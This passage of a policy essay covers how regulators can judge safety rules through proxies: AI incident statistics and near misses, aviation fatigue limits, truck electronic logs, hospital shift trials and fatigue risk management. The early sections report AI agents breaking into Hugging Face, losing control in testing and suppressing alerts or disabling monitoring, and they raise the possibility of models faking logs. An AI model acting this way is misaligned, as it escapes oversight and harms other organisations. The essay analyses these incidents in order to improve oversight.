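If 1,000 deployments fall into ten groups of 100, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 92 independent trials, and the upper bound on the rate rises from 1 in 333 to about 1 in 31. If all the deployments in a group always behaved alike, there would be only ten independent trials, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 4. Nobody knows the right correlation for AI deployments. It probably varies by type of harm, because a rare accident might depend on one customer's unusual setup, while a hidden flaw in training would affect every customer.

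The bound also applies only to the model that produced the record, used in the same way and with the same safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later. A clean record for the older model is some evidence about the newer one, but less if the newer one is more capable or has access to more tools. Early models that couldn't write a working exploit would have had a clean record on autonomous cyberattacks even without safeguards, so that record is no evidence of how well safeguards would work on models that can.

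Counting disasters is also a slow way to judge a law. If a new rule halved the rate of AI catastrophes, from an average of one every 10 years to one every 20, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would rise from about 61% to 78%. So five years without one would be only weak evidence that the rule worked, and a catastrophe in the second year would be only weak evidence that it had failed. By the end of those five years, legislators would probably have amended the rule, and developers would certainly have replaced the models.

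### Near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or because some last safeguard worked. Near misses are useful to a regulator mainly because there are more of them. The link to disasters is

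expected disasters = near misses × share of near misses that become disasters

If a developer has 80 losses of control in a year, chance alone would typically change that number by about nine. A fall to 40 the next year would be hard to explain by chance, unless a few shared flaws had caused most of the 80. A regulator could therefore detect a change in the rate of such incidents within a year or two, while a count of catastrophes might not reveal one in a century.

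But a count of near misses is a proxy too, and it can fail like the others. A developer might prevent 40 harmless escapes, such as agents downloading a file they weren't supposed to, but not the few dangerous ones, which would halve the count and hardly change the risk. Recording how far each model got and what stopped it would help. In the July intrusion, Hugging Face's staff stopped the agents. In Philadelphia, the false tip did no harm because it ended up as spam. The developer's own controls didn't stop the model in time in either case, which makes the incidents more worrying than they would look as two minor entries in a yearly total.

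Regulators can overlook a large share of near misses. Better monitoring finds more of them, so the reported count can rise even as the risk falls. If near misses fell from 100 to 80 while a developer's detection rate rose from 30% to 60%, the reported count would rise from 30 to 48. A regulator that punished the developer for this increase would be punishing it for monitoring better.

Incident totals also depend on how people count. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident, or 700 if each agent counts separately. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control in testing is hard to compare with the advocacy groups' complaint, which describes companies investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and similar events. Readers can't tell from either whether one company's models are safer than another's without a common definition and the number of test runs.

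A regulator can estimate how many incidents everyone has missed if it has two separate sources. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 40 incidents, outside organisations report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer found half of the incidents that outsiders reported, so it probably finds about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of 80. The two lists contain only 50 different incidents, so about 30 remain unknown. The estimate is too low if some incidents are hard for anyone to find, which is likely if models fake their logs.

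The hardest undercount to fix comes from developers' incentives to find and report fewer incidents. Boone notes that Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including an October report that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state had good reason to use that evidence, but other developers can see that a candid report may later appear in a lawsuit. A company that looks less carefully for incidents will also have fewer to disclose.

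To encourage reporting, US aviation waives penalties for some people who report their own violations. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. SB 53 keeps developers' reports out of public records but offers no similar waiver.

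A broad waiver for AI companies would be hard to justify, since it could have protected OpenAI after its models broke into another company. A narrower one might cover only incidents that a developer detects itself, reports promptly and stops before they affect anyone else. The Hugging Face intrusion would not qualify, because the victim found it first. If OpenAI's own monitors caught an escape inside its network and the company reported it promptly, the waiver would apply, and the state would learn of the escape without a subpoena.

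## Duty-time limits and what they did to fatigue, errors and crashes

AI regulators have few ways to check their proxies against real harm, because the worst harms are rare. Fatigue at work is easier to study. Airlines, trucking companies and hospitals have long worked under duty-time limits, which cap working or driving hours or set a minimum amount of rest. Researchers have checked these limits against sleepiness among aircrew, crashes on the road, and errors and deaths in hospitals.

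### Why hours stand in for fatigue

Hours worked are a sensible proxy for fatigue because people generally get more tired the longer they work, a company can plan around a fixed limit, and an inspector can check a roster without examining anyone. But Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen (2025), in *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)*, a review of the EU's limits for airline crews, use a definition of fatigue with four causes: too little sleep, too long awake, the time of day, and workload. Duty length is related to some of these but doesn't measure any of them.

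Suppose two pilots start a ten-hour duty at 18:00. One got up at 07:00, and the other slept in the afternoon until 15:00. When they finish at 04:00, they have the same duty hours, but the first has been awake for 21 hours and the second for 13. Both also finish in the "window of circadian low", roughly 02:00 to 06:00, when the body clock makes people sleepiest.

EU rules account for some of this by varying the limit with the start time and the number of flights. A crew whose body clocks match local time, and who report between 06:00 and 13:29, can work up to 13 hours if they make one or two flights. Each further flight takes half an hour off the limit, so a crew making six flights can work 11 hours. If the crew report between 17:00 and 04:59, the limit for one or two flights is 11 hours. These are basic maximums, and an airline can plan a slightly longer duty on some days, while a captain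 can extend one when something unexpected happens.

The rules use the start time as a proxy for the body clock and the number of flights as a proxy for workload. For sleep, they require a rest period of at least 12 hours before each duty, or as long as the previous duty if that was longer. An airline can't guarantee that the crew sleep during the time off it gives them.

The US limit for truck drivers is simpler. They can drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window, as FreightWaves explains, whether they start at 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. The window keeps running while a driver waits. If a warehouse takes five hours to load the truck, only nine hours of the window remain, so the driver loses two of the 11 permitted driving hours. Many companies pay drivers by the mile, so the driver also loses money.

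### Sleepiness at the start of the descent

The EU has paid for two studies of whether its duty-time limits keep airline crews alert. Both relied mainly on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 means "sleepy, but no effort to keep awake", and 9 means fighting sleep. The researchers counted 7 or more as high fatigue. They looked at ratings from around the top of descent, when the aircraft begins its final descent, usually about 30 minutes before landing. The crew's workload rises from then on, and mistakes become more dangerous.

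The KSS is also a proxy, though a closer one than hours. *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)* (Sallinen, Åkerstedt and colleagues, 2025), which combines the two studies, cites driving experiments in which almost half of the participants had a significantly higher risk of an accident or erratic driving within minutes of rating themselves 7, and almost all did after rating themselves 8 or 9.

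Pilots in both studies also took a reaction-time test, and their results didn't differ significantly between the duties under study and the comparison duties. The researchers concluded that the test wasn't sensitive enough for unsupervised use during real operations. They may be right, but many crews who felt sleepy may still have reacted about as quickly as usual. How alert pilots feel doesn't always match how quickly they react. In an earlier experiment that the report describes, pilots who napped in the cockpit reacted faster afterwards but didn't feel more alert.

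Researchers on the first study used a survey of more than 15,000 crew members and a large set of rosters to find the most tiring kinds of duty, according to *Promoting Rest* (Werfelman, 2019). They chose long night duties and "disruptive" schedules, which cut into normal sleeping hours. Sallinen, van Dijk and colleagues then followed 392 pilots and cabin crew from 24 airlines for up to 14 days each (*A Large-Scale European Union Study of Aircrew Fatigue*, 2021).

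| Type of duty | Probability of high fatigue at top of descent |
|---|---|
| Day | 0.15 |
| Early start | 0.19 |
| Late finish | 0.31 |
| Night (any kind) | 0.34 |
| Night, covering the whole window of circadian low | 0.42 |

At night, duty length mattered less than the researchers expected. High fatigue was more common on night duties of over ten hours (0.41) than on shorter ones (0.32). But when the researchers compared one duty per person and adjusted for age, sex and job, the odds of high fatigue were almost the same for longer and shorter duties. The estimate was imprecise, and they warned against concluding that duty length is unimportant.

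Time of day and sleep were better predictors of fatigue. Working during any part of the window of circadian low roughly tripled the odds of high fatigue, while each extra hour of sleep in the previous 24 reduced the odds by about 14%. By the top of descent, crews whose duties covered the whole window had been awake for nearly 18 hours and had slept for less than four of the previous 24, even though they had worked for only ten hours on average.

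The *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation (FTL) Report* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, concluded that prescriptive limits alone don't prevent high fatigue on night flights. The EU later extended its fatigue-management requirements to all night and late-finishing duties. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,634 volunteers who registered for the study took part, so the exact percentages may not hold for all European crews. But self-selection alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in fatigue between day and night flights.

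### The 2025 study of longer days and more flights

The second study, reported in April 2025, covered very long daytime duties, duties with many flights, flights by crews whose body clocks were out of step, and duties assigned to crews on standby at home.

Roelen and colleagues conclude that the probability of high fatigue rises with the length of a duty. The probability was 0.40 on duties of more than 13 hours that began between 06:00 and 13:29, but the sample contained only 25 of these. The researchers found no difference between duties of 11 to 13 hours and duties of more than 13, so the data do not support 13 hours as the threshold between safe and dangerous duties. Both groups reported more fatigue than crews on shorter duties, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including time awake. Adjusting for time awake may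 hide part of the effect, because long duties keep people awake longer.

Fatigue also rose with the number of flights. Crews who made more than six flights in a duty were more likely to be highly fatigued than crews who made fewer. There was no clear cut-off, although the researchers saw a possible jump between four and five flights. A gradual rise suits the EU's method of cutting the duty limit by half an hour for each extra flight better than it would suit a simple ban on more than six.

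*Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL 2.0)* (Aeschbach, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) used a computer model, the Boeing Alertness Model, to predict sleepiness from the crews' actual duty and sleep times. The predictions mostly followed the same trends as the crews' own ratings, which makes it less likely that the patterns are due to chance in a small sample.

The highest estimated probability of high fatigue in either study was close to 0.7, for overnight duties of more than 11 hours flown by crews in an "unknown state of acclimatisation". The rules use this term when a crew's body-clock time is unknown, as it can be after a stay several time zones away. The duty limit for one or two flights in this state is 11 hours, or 12 if the airline continuously monitors fatigue. Most of the overnight flights were returning to Europe from North and Central America and the Caribbean.

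This figure is alarming but very uncertain, because the sample contained only six duties of more than 11 hours by crews in this state. If four of six people reported high fatigue, the usual 95% interval would run from about 22% to 96%. No crew member on these six duties gave a rating of 8 or 9, so even the sleepiest said they could stay awake without effort. The result justifies collecting more data on these flights, but it doesn't establish that most crews on them are dangerously tired.

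The researchers also examined a limit on time awake, which should be a better proxy than time on duty. When an airline calls in a crew member from standby at home, the standby and the duty together must not keep them awake for more than 18 hours. Only one of the 16 duties in this part of the study ended with a rating of 7 or more, so the cap may well be working. But fatigue was related to crew members' sleep in the previous 24 hours, and not significantly to their time awake. The cap is the same for someone who slept eight hours before getting up and someone who slept four. Roelen and colleagues warn that it may fail when prior sleep is short. This is plausible, though 16 duties are too few to show how often it happens.

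### Why tighter limits might not help

Roelen and colleagues call the basic design of the EU limits sound. Longer duties, more flights and night hours are all associated with more fatigue, so it makes sense to vary the limit with all three. But they think further restrictions on duty length and the number of flights could be ineffective, because so many factors interact. They would prefer airlines to adapt their precautions to each operation.

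The case against a tighter limit is fairly strong for night flights. If an airline cut an overnight duty from 11 hours to ten, the crew would still be working when they would normally be asleep, and might have slept just as little beforehand. The case is weaker for long daytime duties, where fatigue rose with duty length. Neither study tested a tighter limit, so the researchers inferred its effects by comparing duties that crews were already flying.

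EU rules allow "controlled rest", in which one pilot at a time stops work and may sleep in the cockpit, as a remedy for unexpected fatigue. In the second study, 38% of pilots used it at some point, in almost 30% of cases because they expected to be tired. A quarter of the naps whose length pilots reported were longer than the recommended 30 minutes or so. Planning a nap before getting tired is probably sensible, but it makes up for fatigue that the duty limit didn't prevent. Pilots' ratings at the top of descent may also make the schedule look less tiring than it would be without the nap.

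### Electronic logs in trucks

The EU studies measured sleepiness and reaction times but not accidents, because airline accidents are too rare. Truck crashes are common enough to count, and a change in US law in December 2017 let researchers study what happens when drivers start to obey a limit that many had been breaking.

For decades, truck drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From December 18, 2017, nearly all of them had to use electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the change would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

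Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested that prediction with data from about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many large trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the new law hardly affected them. The researchers used eight of these companies as a control group and compared them with small firms, most of which had waited to install the devices. Anything that raised crashes everywhere, such as bad weather, should have affected both groups, so the comparison would remove most of its effect.

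The law clearly improved compliance. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) gives the three researchers' early results. The most serious hours violations fell by about 36% soon after the law took effect and by more than half once strict enforcement began in April 2018. Among drivers who ran a one-truck business, the share of inspections with intentional violations fell from 10.6% to 6.0%.

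Crashes among the small firms did not fall. Weekly crashes involving one-truck businesses were 11.6% higher in 2018 than in the same part of 2017, while those involving large companies fell slightly, which could be due to chance. Freight traffic was growing, so the researchers adjusted for shipping volumes and the number of registered firms. They still found no improvement among the small firms relative to the large companies, and some evidence that crashes increased.

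Unsafe driving, which includes speeding, frequent lane changes and following too closely, may explain this. Inspectors recorded an average of 248 unsafe-driving violations a week by one-truck businesses in 2017 and 356 in 2018, a rise of 43%. Violations by large companies rose 6.5%. The university's summary of the published paper gives an increase of 26% for one-truck businesses.

Scott and colleagues explain the pattern with an idea from criminology called offence displacement, where closer monitoring of one offence leads people to commit others. A driver who used to cover 600 miles in 12 hours averaged 50 miles an hour, but has to average almost 55 to cover the same distance within the 11-hour limit. An inspector who looked only at the electronic log would see that the driver had obeyed the limit, but not how the driver had managed it.

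Even a small increase in unsafe driving could cancel the benefit of better compliance. Suppose fatigue causes 10 of every 100 crashes, and better compliance prevents half of those. If faster driving raises the other 90 by 6%, to about 95, the total is back at 100. The true shares are uncertain, but according to the university's summary, research has linked fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

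The evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence on compliance. An industry critic in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* reported seeing fewer speeding violations, and suggested that the new equipment also lets companies monitor a truck's speed. Monitoring could well restrain drivers at companies whose managers check the data, but it is less likely to restrain a driver who owns the only truck in the business. The critic didn't dispute the finding on crashes.

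The data also end less than nine months after the law took effect, so they can't show whether drivers later adjusted. FreightWaves reports that fatal crashes involving large trucks rose by 5.4% per mile travelled between 2016 and 2020, but too much else changed in those years, including traffic during the pandemic, to tell whether the logs contributed. Some drivers have learned to tamper with the devices. Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026) reports that since April 2026, inspectors who find a log falsified by tampering have had to order the driver off the road.

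### An earlier study that favoured the logs

Before the law, a government-funded study had reached a much more favourable conclusion. *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), which Jeffrey Hickman and colleagues at Virginia Tech wrote for FMCSA, the federal truck-safety agency, compared trucks with and without electronic logs at 11 companies between 2008 and 2012. The trucks drove 15.6 billion miles and had almost 83,000 crashes. Those with electronic logs had 12% fewer crashes per mile and about half as many hours-of-service violations, after adjustment for the company, the year and other safety equipment.

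The companies in this study had chosen to install the devices, and most of the trucks belonged to large fleets. *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (National Academies, 2024) notes that such companies tend to comply better with safety rules anyway. They may also have installed the devices as part of a wider effort to improve safety. At one company, crashes fell by 45% after it introduced the devices, but it had also begun to give more attention to computer models that predict risk. Scott and colleagues studied firms that were required to install the devices, which is closer to the question a legislator faces.

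The two teams also counted different crashes. Hickman and colleagues included minor collisions that only the companies recorded, and these made up almost nine-tenths of the total. The estimated reduction was only 1% for the more serious crashes that federal rules count, which involve a death, an injury needing treatment away from the scene, or a vehicle that has to be towed. It was also 1% for crashes that the researchers linked to fatigue, although they often lacked information on how long the driver had slept.

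Hickman and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant result to too little data. That is reasonable for fatigue-related crashes, where the 95% interval runs from a 20% fall to a 22% rise, but less convincing for the almost 9,000 federally counted crashes, where the interval rules out a fall of more than 8%. If the logs worked mainly by keeping tired drivers off the road, fatigue-related crashes should have fallen the most, and the estimate does not show that they did.

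The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that electronic logs greatly reduced hours violations, but neither found a clear reduction in serious crashes. The logs may still have prevented some minor collisions at large, well-run companies.

### Shorter shifts for hospital doctors

Medicine has the best experiments on duty-time limits, because hospitals can randomly assign doctors to different schedules. In the United States, newly qualified doctors train as residents, called interns in their first year, and traditionally work shifts of 24 hours or more.

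Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, compared two intern schedules at a Boston hospital, a traditional one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one that limited shifts to about 16 hours. Observers followed the interns and recorded their mistakes. Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the one with shorter shifts. Serious diagnostic errors were more than five times as common on the traditional schedule.

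A companion study by Lockley, Cronin and colleagues (2004), *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures*, supports fatigue as the explanation. On the shorter schedule, interns worked 19.5 fewer hours a week and slept 5.8 more. Their attention lapsed less than half as often at night. But the main trial took place at one hospital and was too small to show whether fewer patients came to harm, and the observers knew which schedule the interns were on.

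From 2011, the body that accredits US training programmes limited interns to 16 hours in a row. Two large trials then tested whether hospitals could safely relax the limits on shift length. In the FIRST trial, reported in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2016), 117 surgical programmes either kept the standard rules or could set longer shifts and shorter breaks. Both groups still had to keep to an average of no more than 80 hours a week. Among almost 139,000 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard ones.

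The iCOMPARE trial did much the same in 63 internal medicine programmes. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) compared deaths within 30 days of admission with those in the year before the trial. The rate went from 12.6% to 12.5% under flexible rules and from 12.7% to 12.2% under standard ones. The researchers had decided in advance that flexible rules would pass if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point, which is a generous margin because it would mean ten more deaths per 1,000 patients. The flexible rules passed narrowly, with an upper limit of 0.93 percentage points on the estimated disadvantage.

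These trials are good evidence that relaxing shift-length limits did not cause a large rise in deaths. They are much weaker evidence that fatigue is harmless, because the rules changed sleep very little. *Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (Basner, Asch and colleagues, 2019) measured sleep in part of iCOMPARE and found that interns averaged 6.85 hours a day under flexible rules and 7.03 under standard ones, a difference of about 11 minutes. Senior doctors also catch many of interns' mistakes before a patient dies. The Boston researchers counted errors directly and compared schedules that differed far more.

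### When the work stays the same

A limit on hours doesn't reduce the amount of work, so it can lower fatigue but shift the risk elsewhere. Truck drivers can drive faster to make up the lost time. Hospitals can have doctors hand over their patients more often, or give each doctor more patients.

In the FIRST trial, 46% of residents under the standard rules said they had handed over a patient with an unresolved problem because of the duty-time limits, compared with 32% under the flexible rules. About 13% had left during an operation, compared with 7%. The next doctor may miss something after a handover, but the rates of death and complications were almost identical under both sets of rules. Either the extra handovers did little serious harm, or some other benefit of the standard rules made up for it.

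Workload had a much clearer effect in ROSTERS, a trial in six children's intensive care units. Landrigan, who had also led the Boston trial, reported the results with colleagues in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020). Each unit used two schedules at different times, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and the other with shifts of at most 16 hours. Researchers again looked for serious errors by direct observation and checking medical records.

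This time residents made more serious errors on the schedule with shorter shifts, 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79 on the longer one. The increase in risk was 53% in the trial's statistical model. Tiredness can't easily explain the difference. Barger, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) found in *Effects on Resident Work Hours, Sleep Duration, and Work Experience* that residents on the shorter schedule worked about 6.5 fewer hours a week and slept almost four hours more.

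Residents on the shorter schedule also had more patients, an average of 8.8 each compared with 6.7 on the longer one, because hospitals had to cover more shifts without enough extra doctors. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the increase in errors disappeared. Errors rose at three hospitals, stayed about the same at two and fell at one.

The adjustment makes workload a likely explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned schedules, not numbers of patients. Whatever the cause, patients faced more errors under the shorter schedule as the hospitals ran it. In the Boston trial, by contrast, four interns on the shorter schedule did the work of three on the longer one. The ROSTERS hospitals would have needed about 31% more residents on duty to bring the workload back down from 8.8 patients per resident to 6.7, and a limit on shift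 length doesn't require hospitals to add residents.

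## Fatigue risk management systems

A fatigue risk management system (FRMS) deals with fatigue more directly than a limit on hours. The employer predicts when workers will be tired, measures whether they are, and changes the work in response. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, lets countries offer airlines an FRMS as an alternative to the standard duty-time limits. An airline that uses one still has maximum duty times and minimum rest periods, but it proposes its own figures, which the national regulator must approve.

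Fatigue risk management systems grew out of a wider change in workplace safety law. *Fatigue risk management* (Gander, Hartley and colleagues, 2011) traces that change to Britain's Robens Report of 1972, which held that "those that create the risk are best placed to manage it". Coglianese and Crum make a similar case for letting AI developers write their own safety plans.

### One roster, from plan to review

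Air New Zealand's flights between Auckland and Chicago show how the steps fit together. The flight home takes more than 16 hours, longer than the usual legal limits allow. The airline had to give its regulator a safety case, a structured argument that the flights would be safe enough, and then collect data once they began. *Managing the challenge of fatigue for pilots operating ultra-long range flights* (Signal, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Air New Zealand paid for the study and some of its staff took part, but university researchers analysed the data.

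Planners start by predicting fatigue from the roster. Crews spent four or five nights in Chicago, left at about 21:00 and landed in Auckland at about 06:30. The airline put four pilots on board so that they could take turns sleeping, and gave them at least 48 hours off before the trip and 96 hours after it. The stay in Chicago should have moved the pilots' body clocks close to Chicago time, so that the landing would feel like midday.

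The airline then monitored 72 pilots from December 2018. They wore wrist monitors that recorded their sleep, rated their own fatigue and sleepiness, and took reaction-time tests in flight. On the way home, the pilots who would land the aircraft slept for 3.4 hours on average, while the relief pilots, who flew only the cruise, slept for almost 3.9. Crews slept best in the second half of the flight, which suggests that their body clocks had stayed closer to New Zealand time, by which they were landing early in the morning.

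An FRMS also includes investigations of events. If a captain on this route reported nodding off before the descent, investigators would check how long the captain had slept, which rest break they had taken and whether other crews had reported the same problem. *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* (Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) describes such investigations as looking for causes in the system instead of someone to blame. It found only one study of a fatigue reporting system, in which the reports revealed hazards that had otherwise gone unnoticed.

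The employer sets precautions according to a simple product:

fatigue risk = likelihood of fatigue × consequence of an error

Landing pilots should get the best rest because their errors could be far more serious than those of relief pilots, who may be equally tired at the end of a flight. Air New Zealand originally advised landing pilots to take the first and third of four breaks, as on its other routes. After the first study, it recommended the second and fourth, which come later in the night and leave less time awake before landing.

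The last step is to check whether the change worked. A second study followed 75 pilots. At first most crews kept to their old habits, but after the airline sent them a short video, the landing crew took the last break about 70% of the time. On average, pilots didn't sleep longer in flight than in the first study. The pandemic cut the final phase short at 22 pilots, so the study could have missed a real improvement.

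The airline had also replaced one of the two captains with a more junior pilot. Fatigue didn't rise on average, but the remaining captains tended to report a heavier workload and less sleep on the way home. With only 15 to 17 landing captains in each study, these differences could be due to chance. The system had exposed a wrong assumption and changed what crews did, which a fixed limit could not have done, but the studies hadn't yet shown that crews were less tired.

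### What a fatigue model calculates

Airlines often make the first prediction with a biomathematical model, which estimates alertness from the time of day and a person's sleep. In a presentation published by ICAO, the body-clock part of alertness follows a smooth daily wave that peaks between 17:00 and 18:00 and is lowest between 05:00 and 06:00. The sleep part is low just after waking, peaks two to four hours later and then declines. With the peak at 17:30, a simple version of the wave is

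body-clock part = A × cos(15° × (t − 17.5))

where t is the hour on the person's body clock and A is the size of the daily swing above or below average.

For the Auckland landing, a planner who assumes that the crew have adjusted to Chicago time would set t at 12, which gives +0.13A, slightly better than the daily average. Signal and colleagues put the landing at about 07:30 on the body clock of a pilot who hasn't adjusted, which gives −0.87A, close to the worst point of the day. Both calculations use the same roster and hours of sleep, so a wrong assumption about the body clock can be enough to make the prediction reassuring when it should be worrying.

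Fatigue models are fairly good at predicting how tired people feel. *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of research on pilots, truck drivers and astronauts, describes a test of one model on data from 324 airline pilots. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the pilots' own fatigue ratings but only 0.57 with their reaction times, which means it accounted for about a third of the variation in reaction times. The model also overestimated fatigue in the morning and underestimated it in the evening, which could lead a planner to move work to the wrong part of the day.

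Fatigue models are cheap to run on a large scale. *Modelling the root causes of fatigue and associated risk factors* applied one to 8,476 Brazilian aircrew rosters, far more than researchers could check with wrist monitors. But *Validation of Fatigue Modeling Predictions in Aviation Operations* warns that nobody has independently validated most models for the operations in which airlines use them. IATA, the airlines' trade association, presents the scores as a way to compare rosters in *Uses and Limitations of Biomathematical Fatigue Models* (2025). A score of 70 on one route may not mean the same as 70 on another, and IATA's companion paper, *Applications of Biomathematical Fatigue Models* (2025), says that airlines must validate any maximum score in the operation where they apply it.

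### Closer to the harm, but still a proxy

ICAO is only partly right to call an FRMS performance-based, or outcome-based. An FRMS requires the airline to achieve an acceptable level of fatigue, but fatigue is itself a proxy for accidents. An FRMS is also partly management-based, since it relies on the airline's own plan.

As in the EU studies, pilots' ratings didn't always match their reaction times. On the Auckland–Chicago route, pilots felt sleepier on the longer flight home than on the way out, but on most measures their reactions were no slower.

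Some precautions also reduce risk without making anyone less tired. *Preparing Safety Cases for Operating Outside Prescriptive Fatigue Risk Management Regulations* (Gander, Mangie and colleagues, 2017) describes how Delta Air Lines has the relief pilot do the administrative work from the start of the descent, so that the other two pilots can concentrate on flying. This could well prevent errors by tired pilots, but it wouldn't lower their sleepiness ratings.

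### Five evaluations of whole systems

Sprajcer and colleagues reviewed 231 documents, selected from 2,129 records. About 40% only described systems or gave guidance. Most of the rest dealt with parts of a fatigue risk management system, such as a model or a training course. Only five evaluated a whole system: Barger and colleagues (2017) on firefighters, Dara (2019) on nurses, Fourie and colleagues (2010) on transport organisations, Smiley and colleagues (2010) on professional drivers, and Lamp and colleagues (2019) on airline pilots.

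| Evaluation | Design and sample | Main result | Formal risk assessment | Objective measures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barger and colleagues | Random allocation of 34 fire stations, with over 500 firefighters; surveys a year apart | 49% reported sleeping longer, against 23% without the programme | Not specified | None |
| Dara | 36 intensive care nurses before, during and after | Less fatigue and sleepiness, better awareness of the situation | Not specified | No sleep data, although the study collected them |
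| Fourie and colleagues | Interviews with 59 people; 12 organisations | Six organisations reported better safety | Yes | None |
| Smiley and colleagues | 77 drivers before and after | Better sleep, fewer near misses and accidents | No | Sleep, reaction times, accidents |
| Lamp and colleagues | 40 pilots on 80 long-haul flights, some under an FRMS and some under standard rules | FRMS flights no worse on sleep, performance or fatigue | Yes | Sleep and performance, but not accidents |

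The firefighter study has the best design for showing cause and effect, because it assigned stations to the programme at random. (Sprajcer and colleagues call it a randomised trial, although they also write that they found no randomised controlled trials.) But the firefighters knew whether they were in the programme, and all the results are self-reported. The programme consisted of sleep education, screening for sleep disorders, blackout shades and a napping policy. These are sensible measures for people who sleep at work, but the programme apparently lacked the risk assessment that Sprajcer and colleagues consider the core of an FRMS.

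Smiley and colleagues used much better measures, including accidents, but had no comparison group, so something else may have made the roads safer during the study. Their programme screened drivers for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, and treated those who had it. The drivers reported no improvement in their schedules. If the programme did prevent accidents, it probably did so by treating apnoea and teaching drivers about sleep, which a company could do equally well under fixed hours.

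Sprajcer and colleagues conclude that an FRMS probably works, because its parts reduced fatigue or improved safety when researchers tested them separately. That inference is reasonable, but the parts may not work as well together. If a company buys a fatigue model, runs a training course and opens a reporting line, but its managers ignore them, it has done little about fatigue.

### Eighty long-haul flights

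The pilot study is the most relevant of the five because it compared an FRMS with ordinary duty-time rules. It is also the only one published in a peer-reviewed journal. US rules let an airline exceed the limits if it shows that its alternative is at least as safe. According to a presentation by VTTI, a transport research institute at Virginia Tech, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the airline's safety case and its plan for collecting data. If the agency judges the flights safe enough to study, it issues an exemption so that the airline can collect the evidence.

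Lamp and colleagues studied 40 pilots on 80 flights between the United States and either Taiwan or Australia. Some flights stayed within the standard limits, while others exceeded them and used an FRMS. The researchers compared how much pilots slept on board, their scores on tests of mental performance, and their own ratings of fatigue and sleepiness. Pilots on the FRMS flights did no worse on any of these measures.

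The statistical method is called a non-inferiority test. As in the iCOMPARE trial of doctors' shifts, researchers first choose a margin, the largest disadvantage they would accept. The new arrangement passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin. An ordinary test looks for a difference between two groups, but failing to find one doesn't show that they are alike, because the study may be too small. Lamp (2018), in *Health and Safety in Commercial Aviation*, argued that non-inferiority exactly fits the FAA's question of whether a flight outside the rules is as safe as one within them.

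Suppose the margin is 30 minutes of sleep, and pilots on FRMS flights sleep ten minutes less on average. If the 95% interval runs from 25 minutes less to five minutes more, the FRMS passes. If a smaller study gives the same average but an interval from 40 minutes less to 20 more, it fails. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

### How much "no worse" can prove

A non-inferiority result depends on the margin, and researchers may have little evidence for choosing one. Delta's safety case is an example. An FAA rule gave the pilot who would land the aircraft a rest period in the second half of the duty. On shorter flights with three pilots, this unintentionally forced that pilot to take the last of three breaks. Delta wanted to let that pilot choose the second or third. It analysed a month's schedule of 4,151 flights and argued that the third break often came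 at a bad time for sleep.

The FAA wasn't satisfied and asked for a new study. In 280 surveys, pilots slept about as long in either break. The FAA then asked for a formal test of equivalence, which checks whether a difference is small in both directions. Nobody had good data on how much lost sleep would matter after such short breaks, so the researchers set the margin at 15% of average sleep, or 13 minutes. The 90% interval for the difference ran from seven minutes less sleep to eight minutes more, so the second break passed. It would have failed with a margin of five minutes. Gander and colleagues advised caution, partly because they had no evidence to support the 13-minute margin.

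Even with a well-chosen margin, the test can't show that an FRMS makes flying safer than the standard rules do, or that the standard rules are safe. *Non-inferiority trials*, a guide to the method in medicine, points out that two equivalent treatments can both be ineffective. High fatigue was common on night duties in the EU studies, so an FRMS could match the fixed limits on such flights and still leave many pilots very sleepy.

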